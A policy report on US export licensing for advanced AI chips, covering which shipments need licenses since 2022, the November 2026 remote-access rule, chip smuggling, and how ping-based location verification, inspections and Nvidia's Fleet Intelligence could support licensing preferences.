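# Export licensing preferences for AI chips that carry location verification

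## How AI chip exports are licensed, and where a license is needed now

An export licensing preference is easier treatment under export controls for goods or buyers that meet a stated condition. For artificial intelligence (AI) chips, several proposals would make the condition location verification, which means an exporter or regulator has some way to check where a chip is after it has gone abroad. Others would add usage reporting, meaning periodic statements about who uses the computing power and how much. In return, the seller might ship without applying for a license, sell more chips under a cap, face a more favorable standard of review or get a faster decision. A seller who doesn't want the feature can still go through ordinary licensing, whereas a mandate would require the feature on every controlled chip.

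The idea is mainly a matter of US policy. As Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad. Since 2022, the US government has restricted where those chips may go. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules for civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It also decides license applications.

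### Licenses, exceptions and review policies

An export license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send specific goods, in a specific quantity, to a specific buyer for a specific use. The company sending the goods applies for the license. This is usually the exporter, but the rules also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a distributor in Singapore that resells servers to Indonesia may also have to apply. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists as export control partners.

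US export licensing can apply to chips that never enter the United States. Foreign factories, chiefly in Taiwan, make most AI chips, and the foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods that such factories make with certain US technology or equipment. Without that rule, most of the licensing described here would cover few chips.

A company can avoid applying for a license in two main ways. One is a license exception, a standing permission in the rules. The exporter checks that the shipment meets the stated conditions, keeps the records and ships, usually without BIS reviewing the transaction first. The other is a validated end user authorization, under which BIS reviews the buyer once, in advance, and suppliers may then ship listed goods to that buyer without a separate license each time. The work therefore falls on the buyer, before the first shipment. BIS opened this program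 to data centers in October 2024. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the agency promised a "thorough" review that could cover an operator's customers, security measures and compliance procedures, and it also wanted the host government to give assurances that the technology would be safe.

A license review policy does less than a license exception. The exporter must still apply and wait, and the policy only sets whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review with no declared leaning. In January 2026, for instance, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but exporters needed a license both before and after the change. A preference that offers only a presumption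 of approval would therefore leave the paperwork and most of the delay in place, while an exception would remove both.

### How a chip comes under control

Whether a shipment needs a license depends first on the chip. BIS measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers involved

A chip's TPP is its highest result across the number formats it supports. The H200, a data center chip from Nvidia, the largest US designer of AI chips, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. That is well over 4,800, the main threshold for the strictest category of chip. Some chips with a lower TPP are also controlled if they pack a lot of computing into a small area of silicon.

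The next factor is the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, which can overlap, and three matter for AI chips: D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries in D:5, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The rules usually treat Macau like a D:5 country.

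An exporter needs a license to send an H200 to China because China is in D:5. Malaysia is in none of the three groups, and for most of the period since 2022 a Malaysian company could buy the same chip without a US license. However, if the Malaysian company's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, the exporter needs a license to ship the chip to Malaysia. Since November 2026, the intended use can also affect whether a license is needed.

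### Where exporters have needed a license since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and aimed them at China. They covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions with slower links that fell outside the rule. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) rewrote the technical thresholds around TPP and extended the license requirement to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which at the time included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also added the ownership test, so that a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau could not avoid the control by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere.

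The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (the *Framework*) went much further by requiring a license to send advanced chips "to any end user in any destination". BIS would judge applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security terms the recipient accepted. The agency reasoned that some risk of theft or diversion exists even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally with good controls of its own. It also pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips.

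The worldwide requirement would have been unworkable without alternatives to the ordinary license, and the rule provided several. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary for traders, describes an exception for limited amounts of computing power that was open to every country outside the arms-embargoed group. The rule also split validated end users into two classes. "Universal" users, from the United States and certain allied countries, could build data centers in most of the world on a single authorization, while "National" users could build only in specified locations. Nearly all trade would have used some kind of preference, with the ordinary license as the fallback.

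On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to an update to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

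On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a license to ship advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) says this closed an enforcement gap that may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licenses. Trump administration officials disputed that the gap ever existed.

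The table follows a chip of the H200's class through these changes.

| Period | To a Chinese company in China | To a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | License needed | No license |
| From the October 2023 rule | License needed | No license |
| AI Diffusion Rule, published January 2025 | License needed | License due to become necessary on May 15, 2025 |
| Non-enforcement, May 2025 to November 2026 | License needed | No license in practice |
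| Since November 19, 2026 | License needed | License needed |

### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

The replacement is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it binds exporters immediately and the agency takes comments afterwards. Johnson notes that this route bypasses much of the normal rulemaking process, and that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the power to use it. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, so the terms could still change.

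In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Anyone hoping to add a preference for verified chips may therefore have to persuade more than one office.

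Companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The requirement does not apply to buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided the exporter files reports. The rule also restores the older license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the Diffusion Rule had merged into its worldwide requirement.

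*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a two-tier system in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring chips into Singapore without a license, while Singaporean and other non-US operators need one. Singapore's ministries responded that they were talking to US authorities about "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". They did not mention location verification, but a licensing preference for verified chips could be one way to provide that access.

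The rule's summary and its opening list of changes include no policy for how BIS will review license applications for the five countries, and neither mentions location verification. The only review policy they include is case-by-case review for the new control on data centers.

**Data centers that serve Chinese customers.** Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export of the hardware (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could therefore use restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

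The new control depends on how a chip will be used and applies worldwide. A supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, which is small by the standards of commercial data centers. It equals around 760 H200s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or around 330 of Nvidia's later B200s, at about 36,000 each.

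Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how far the control extends:

- An operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites if those sites are networked to run as a unified whole. The rule adds "linked data centers" together.
- A data center that bought its chips for permitted customers and later takes on Chinese ones above the threshold needs a license at that point, even if its owner had no part in the original export.
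- Export rules often disregard a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled US parts. That allowance does not apply here.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of shops and social media. It says they do not pose the same threat to national security.

**The 90-day period.** Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. The rule gives this period only to those existing services. An exporter shipping to Malaysia has needed a license since November 19, apart from a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way. Some press accounts have misreported the 90-day period. Garekar wrote that the whole rule would take effect after 90 days, and Johnson wrote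 that companies with pending chip sales had 90 days to get licenses.

It's less clear what happens to operators who served Chinese customers in the past. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's statements about the legal status of those arrangements as significant but contestable.

Factories that make advanced chips for outside designers, and companies that package and test chips, must presume that a chip belongs to the strictest control category unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained in its earlier April rule that they can overcome this presumption in several ways, such as by working with designers the agency has approved. The November rule removes some of these options for designers in countries subject to a license requirement.

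The rule also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement, several of its license exceptions, and its control on the trained parameters of AI models. It keeps an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS could have adapted the deleted exceptions to favor chips with location verification, but such a preference will now need new regulatory text.

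### Diversion

BIS chose the five countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to an unauthorized destination or user. The worry is that a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore ends up in China.

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is good evidence that smuggling is large, but the true figure could be much higher or lower. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models to estimate the total, but these depend on a guess about how much smuggling nobody has detected.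 Feldgoise pointed out in the interview that the result depends heavily on whether the hidden share is 50% or 90%. If it is 50%, the total is twice what investigators have found, and if it is 90%, the total is ten times as much.

The way AI chips are made and sold makes them easy to divert. A designer such as Nvidia often doesn't sell to the final user. The chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, each of which can misstate the chip's next destination. Most chips are also made abroad, so US officers have little chance to stop them at a border. BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' own disclosures, and it sends officials overseas to check on buyers. These methods catch smugglers, but Feldgoise argues that enforcement could never stop every chip and should aim to break up the large smuggling rings, and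 that the present system is struggling to do even that for AI chips.

Location verification directly addresses chip diversion, since a diverted chip is in the wrong place or the wrong hands, and often both. It does much less to address remote access. If a company in Beijing rents a server in the Malaysian state of Johor over the internet, the server is still at the location listed in its export papers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centers across Southeast Asia, raises both concerns. Garekar describes it as a target of the new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies, while Johnson cites reports that some of the chips in its $12 billion of deals with Nvidia may have gone to China. US and Singaporean authorities are both investigating. A location check could help establish where the chips went, but finding out who used the ones that stayed would require some form of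 usage reporting.

### Where a preference has something to offer

A preference is worth having only where the exporter would otherwise need a license. A Japanese company buying H200s for its own use in Japan needs none today, so an exception for verified chips would give it no reason to pay for location verification. The same is true of Microsoft in Malaysia, because the reporting exclusion already covers it. A preference could help a Malaysian-owned operator, whose suppliers have had to apply for a license since November 19.

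Every advanced chip sent to China needs a license, but proof of a chip's location cannot help an application that the US government refuses because it doesn't want a Chinese company to have the chip. Location evidence is most useful to buyers whose purchases BIS would approve if it could be sure the chips would stay where they were sent. At present, these are mainly non-US companies in the five countries and in parts of groups D:1 and D:4. Even for them, a preference that lifted only the destination requirement would leave the control on serving Chinese customers in force.

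The set of such buyers also changes with the rules. If the Diffusion Rule had taken effect, it would have included companies almost everywhere. Between May 2025 and November 2026, a Malaysian-owned buyer with no Chinese parent could get the same chips without a license, so a preference for verified chips would not have helped it.

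## What a chip can prove about its location and use

A Malaysian operator that wants easier licensing would have to show the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that its chips are still in Malaysia, or at least that they aren't in China. Ping-based location verification is the leading candidate for doing this remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, times the reply and works out how far away the chip could be.

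### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, set out the method in 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* presents it as a way for owners to make checkable claims about roughly where their chips are. It would not let a government monitor chips without the owner's cooperation. A check has four steps:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that the server has not used before.
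2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key held in its hardware and sends the signature back.
3. The server records the time and checks that the signature matches the chip's key. Because the challenge was new, the reply can't be a recording of an earlier one.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The formula for the last step is

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

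Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If a chip's reply reaches a server 4 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has traveled at most 800 km out and back, so the chip is within 400 km of the server.

Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur. A circle with a 400 km radius around it covers most of peninsular Malaysia, all of Singapore and part of Sumatra, in Indonesia. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fiber. The 4-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, but it doesn't show which data center the chip is in, or even which country.

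The true distance is usually well below the maximum because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment slows the signal, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius, so a reply from a chip 30 km from the server could easily be consistent with a distance of 400 km.

Delay can make a chip seem farther away but not nearer, because an operator can hold back a reply but can't make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner notes that added delay would expand the area where the chip might be. If that area grew to include an adversary's territory, the company would have to alert the authorities.

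This protection depends on the speed used in the formula. Signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond through air, which would put the chip in the example within 600 km and still exclude China. A system can produce tighter estimates by comparing each reply with the usual delays on the local network, but it relies on the network behaving normally. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that a capable adversary could distort such estimates in either direction, and that the servers could be compromised.

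One server can only place the chip within a circle, so the method needs several. If a second server, in Singapore, gets a reply from the same chip in 1.5 milliseconds, the chip is within 150 km of Singapore and within 400 km of Kuala Lumpur. The overlap covers Singapore, southern Malaysia and a nearby strip of Indonesia. More servers shrink the overlap and make the result less dependent on any one of them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing servers densely near countries with a high risk of diversion.

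### How precise the answer is

Published estimates of the method's accuracy range from about 20 miles to a whole country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports a location mandate, estimates about 50 miles. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the method would give a general, country-level location.

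These estimates are compatible because accuracy depends on how close the nearest server is and how direct the cables are. An accuracy of 20 miles (32 km) allows about a third of a millisecond for the whole round trip, which a chip can meet only if a server is nearby and there is very little added delay.

The precision a licensing preference needs depends on what the chip must prove. If the condition is that chips stay out of China, identifying the country is enough for chips in Malaysia or Singapore. If chips must stay in the licensed country, the border between those two is a problem, because a data center in southern Johor can be less than 20 miles from one in Singapore. If the license specifies a particular building, a timed reply can't confirm the address.

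Fist argued that BIS has no idea which exported chips to investigate first, and that even rough locations would let it set aside those that very probably haven't been smuggled. For this to work, BIS or the exporter also needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry that ties every chip to a location.

A larger gap comes before the chip is running. A chip in a crate or warehouse has no power or network connection, so it can't respond to a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method would miss any diversion between export and installation, when a chip may pass through a distributor and a reseller. A chip diverted at that stage might never respond, so a preference also needs a rule for unresponsive chips.

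### How it compares with other ways of checking

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assessed the main alternatives in October 2026. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that a regulator can check the result, the result is precise enough to use, cheating is hard, and the check works more than once. Only physical inspection and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

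Avellar and Grunewald rated the effectiveness of several of the same methods on their own scale. The table shows both assessments.

| Method | How it works | CSET's four criteria | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and checks serial numbers | Meets all four | High |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in a chip that the inspector picks | Falls short | High |
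| Video inspection | An inspector watches live video from the data center | Falls short | Medium |
| Inventory tools | The operator's software lists its chips and sites | Falls short | Not rated |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | A receiver works out its position from satellite signals | Falls short | Not rated |
| Network-based location | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | Falls short | Not rated |
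| Ping-based verification | Trusted servers time a signed reply | Meets all four | High |

The two assessments disagree most about mail-in inspection. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would choose a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. They argue that the burden would be small because data centers already replace chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center found that about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. But they acknowledge that staff would need training to recognize substituted chips, which is the kind of security problem CSET's criteria are meant to identify.

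Physical inspection is the most direct check, but people have allegedly deceived inspectors too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment that accuses three men affiliated with Super Micro, a US server maker, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China and staging equipment for an inspection. They recommend that inspectors test that the hardware works, in addition to reading its labels. Because inspections are slow and expensive, Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for following up anomalies found by cheaper methods.

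Video is cheaper than a visit, but AI has made convincing fake footage easier to produce, so Avellar and Grunewald would have the inspector give unpredictable instructions during the session. They also warn that checks on AI chips could fail, as nuclear inspections once did, if they only confirmed what operators had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

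CSET recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets its four criteria. An exporter applying for a preference could then choose between inspections and timed replies. A small operator with one site might find an inspection simpler, while a company with chips in many countries would probably prefer timed replies because they are automated.

### What the checks cost

The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare physical inspection with ping-based verification. For each scenario, it modeled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips the method would be expected to detect. According to Feldgoise, ping-based verification detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

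Because the result holds across so many scenarios, it doesn't depend on one guess about, for example, the amount of smuggling. But it is a comparison of value for money, so ping-based verification could be the better value in every scenario and still miss a large share of diverted chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the method has serious limitations, and he called the amount of smuggling it would deter "unknowable". He recommended keeping physical inspections as a supplement, especially for follow-up enforcement.

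Avellar and Grunewald give cost estimates from the earlier IAPS work. Developing the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, would cost less than $1 million. A network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is $25 to $125 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips, or $2.50 to $12.50 over a million. Advanced AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so even a modest saving in licensing time could cover the direct cost. These figures leave out the cost of investigating suspicious results and any sales lost because customers don't want monitoring.

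### What Nvidia's monitoring software does

Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence. When the company announced it in December 2025, it described an optional service that the customer installs and said that Nvidia chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Neither BIS nor an exporter can therefore switch the service on remotely; someone who controls the servers has to install it.

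The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, including power use, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is. It is read-only, so it can't change how the chips are set up. According to Nvidia's later product description, the service is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants, and the agent's code is open for inspection.

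The service can also check a chip's identity and integrity through attestation, in which the chip signs measurements of its state with a key that traces back to Nvidia. Another Nvidia service compares these measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail, daily or on demand. The customer can download the results in a report.

It's less clear how the software establishes location. Nvidia's product description refers to "compute zones", which are groups of servers that the customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. It doesn't mention measuring communication delays, but TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported before the release that the software would use the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also describes the use of communication delay, combined with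 server readings.

If the customer simply assigns a server to a zone labeled "Johor", attestation proves that the chip is genuine, but its location rests on the customer's word. That is close to an inventory tool, which CSET found insufficiently secure. If Nvidia also times signed replies from several servers, the evidence of location is much stronger. BIS would need to know which kind of evidence a Fleet Intelligence report contained before using it to give an exporter easier licensing treatment.

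On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting AI chips to others) outside the United States. Nvidia said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that the company would keep visiting customer sites to check shipments. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's assessment that the wider compliance program is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

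Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has announced no start date or list of chip models, and hasn't said what will happen to operators who refuse or whether BIS will get the data outside audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring program to qualify for official partner status, which suggests that Nvidia may use commercial benefits as leverage. The software remains optional for other buyers, so Nvidia is already supplying both monitored and unmonitored chips.

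Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are estimated to have moved into China in 2024 and 2025. Its users so far are mostly companies that chose to install it, which a smuggler has no reason to do. A licensing preference could draw in more honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if a promise to use it helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This is one seller's view, but the company operates in the region where BIS has just imposed a license requirement.

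### What works on current chips

Ping-based verification doesn't require a new chip design. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that companies could deploy it in about a year, using a firmware update and a network of servers. Developers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has been more doubtful. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements proposed in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The bill would make location verification mandatory on exported AI chips. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could do it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes that report, notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond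 to a request to confirm it. Together, Foster's account and the H100 prototype make it hard to argue that the method is technically impossible. But nobody has yet reported running it reliably across many countries against people who are trying to defeat it, which is a harder test.

Support also varies by chip generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but it offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. A preference that relied on Nvidia's current product for signed proof of identity would therefore exclude the H200, though one that accepted any adequate method might include it if someone turned the H100 prototype into a working service.

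Other features would need further research or new hardware:

- **Stronger proof of identity.** A timed reply shows where the key is, and the method assumes that the key is still inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access could potentially extract it. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.
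- **Automatic enforcement.** The 2024 IAPS paper suggests that regulators might one day slow down or lock chips that are in restricted places. This would depend on control mechanisms that chipmakers have yet to introduce. Ping-based verification only supplies information.
- **Proof of use from the chip itself.** A record of which customer used a chip and what it computed, in a form that the operator couldn't alter, would probably need new security features in the hardware. Fleet Intelligence's readings don't amount to this.

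### Location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald separate three things that an export license may depend on: where the chip is, who has access to it and what they do with it. A valid reply to a timed challenge is evidence only of location. The Washington Examiner article presents this as an advantage for privacy, because the chip can confirm its location without sending any other data, but it also means BIS learns nothing about the customer.

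A location check could expose a chip smuggled to Shenzhen, which is a problem whoever uses it, so Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes too far in concluding that location tracking has little value for national security. But the check can't enforce the November 2026 control on renting chips to Chinese companies, because it doesn't show who is using a chip. The article gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for a US company, or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

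An operator in Johor with 2,000 H200s would exceed the rule's threshold, equivalent to around 760 H200s, if it rented 800 of them to a company headquartered in Beijing, but not if it rented the company 700. All 2,000 chips would give the same location replies in both cases.

Usage reporting is meant to fill this gap. To apply the threshold, BIS would need to know how much computing power each customer gets and who ultimately owns that customer. Data centers that BIS has approved as validated end users must already keep inventory logs and submit reports twice a year, but an inventory of the operator's chips doesn't necessarily show who rents them.

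A usage report is also weaker evidence than a signed location reply because it normally comes from the operator, who could lose business or a license by reporting a prohibited customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor examines how much capacity a cloud provider has supplied to its customers. They rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. Readings from Fleet Intelligence could help an auditor. If an operator reported that 500 chips were idle while the readings showed them running at full power, the auditor would have good reason to ask who was using them.

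Checks on customers' identities can begin before any chip leaves the exporter. Avellar and Grunewald recommend searching corporate filings and other public records for hidden links to restricted companies. This screens only the buyer at the time of sale and can't detect a tenant who signs up a year later, so the operator would have to run similar checks on its own customers.

Finding out what a customer does with the chips is harder still, and it matters under the November rule because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems. A Chinese company could rent 800 H200s to recommend videos without triggering the data center control, but would trigger it by training a language model on the same chips. Power and activity readings show how heavily a chip is being used, which may not be enough to distinguish the two uses. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the declared use with the customer's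 line of business, but rate this check's effectiveness as low. ByteDance, for example, runs recommender systems and also trains language models, so its line of business wouldn't show which it was using the chips for.

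## Preferences written into US rules and drafts

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made location verification part of the application for one kind of licensing preference. Over the next two years, US officials drafted or issued three more preferences for AI chips, based on monitoring by the exporter, limits on a chip's performance and US ownership of the buyer. The preferences based on performance and ownership are in force, but neither is granted for location verification.

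### National validated end users, January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule offered national validated end user status to data center operators that wanted large numbers of chips in a single country. The company that owned the chips applied, and any other company that ran them needed its own approval. Operators from almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group could apply, but each approval covered one country, so a Malaysian operator expanding into Thailand would have needed a second one. The rule was unclear about whether the United States had to reach an arrangement with the operator's government. One passage made this a condition of eligibility, while another let officials decide whether to seek assurances.

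The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required each applicant to give an overview of its ability to verify that its chips "have not been moved from the specific country authorized". It suggested, for example, checking "the ping times to nearby secure servers", a form of location verification.

This was a light requirement. BIS asked applicants to describe a capability and let them choose another method. It set no accuracy standard or schedule for checks, and it didn't specify who should run the servers or whether the agency would see the results. The guidelines that operators had to follow after approval covered security, staff, customers and record-keeping in detail but included no location check of this kind. An operator could have formally satisfied the condition with a weak system, such as pings from servers it controlled.

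Other parts of the rule would have covered some of what timed replies miss:

- Operators had to plan the security of each shipment with the chip supplier, keep a chain of custody, check the chips on arrival and report any theft or loss within 30 days. This addressed the period before installation.
- Twice a year, they had to account for the chips at each facility, including any that they had lost, damaged, moved or resold.
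- They also had to send BIS a list of current customers twice a year. This was a limited form of usage reporting, because a list of names doesn't show how much computing power each customer uses.

BIS asked only national applicants about verifying location, not "universal" validated end users, which came from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. Yet universal users' limits also depended on where their chips were. Each could put no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. To enforce those limits, BIS would have relied mainly on the company's own accounts and on audits. It therefore asked about location verification only where it trusted the buyer or the country less.

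Suppliers could ship to an operator with National status without a separate license for each shipment, up to a limit that rose every quarter until 2027. The table compares the quantities allowed this way with those allowed under the ordinary license route for a country such as Malaysia, counting each H200 as about 15,800 TPP.

| Route | Limit on installed TPP | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
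| Ordinary licenses, whole country, through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Same, with the largest increase for government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One national validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One national validated end user, late 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| One national validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

By 2027, one approved operator could have installed more than six times as much computing power in Malaysia as all the country's buyers combined could have obtained through ordinary licenses without extra government assurances. Several national users could operate in the same country, each with its own limit, and their chips didn't count against the country's allocation. BIS would presume approval of ordinary applications until the country reached its allocation, then deny them. An operator planning a data center with 60,000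 H200s would have had little choice but to seek national status, while a buyer of a few hundred chips could have used the rule's low-volume exception.

BIS chose the limits to keep these operators about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced AI models. It aimed to decide complete applications from universal applicants within 30 days but set no such target for national applicants.

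The size of this reward is weak evidence of how much BIS valued location verification alone, because operators had to meet other requirements too. They had to meet "FedRAMP High", the US government's security standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and pay for an outside assessment every year. They also had to vet staff and stop depending on advanced chips and network equipment from companies headquartered in the arms-embargoed countries. Compared with those demands, a server network costing at most $125 per chip a year would have been a minor expense. Operators that turned down national status would probably have done so for reasons other than location verification.

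The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the rule in November 2026, having never enforced it. Morrison Foerster doesn't list the location question among the surviving parts. The wider validated end user program for data centers is older than the rule, but BIS added the location question only in January 2025. There is therefore no record of which verification systems BIS would have accepted.

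### The draft worldwide rule, early 2026

The Trump administration's first attempt at a replacement would have applied monitoring to the smallest buyers instead of the largest. On February 26, 2026, a government website listed a Commerce Department draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" as under review by other agencies. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) describes a rule that would have required companies to get US permission for virtually all AI chip exports.

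Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters on March 5 on a document about the draft, set out conditions that grew with the size of the installation:

- Below 1,000 chips, the sale could be exempt from licensing if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to run software that stopped them from being linked with other chips into a cluster.
- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the United States.
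- For up to 200,000 chips, US export control officials might also visit the site.
- For 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering whether to require security guarantees or investment by the buyer's country in US data centers.

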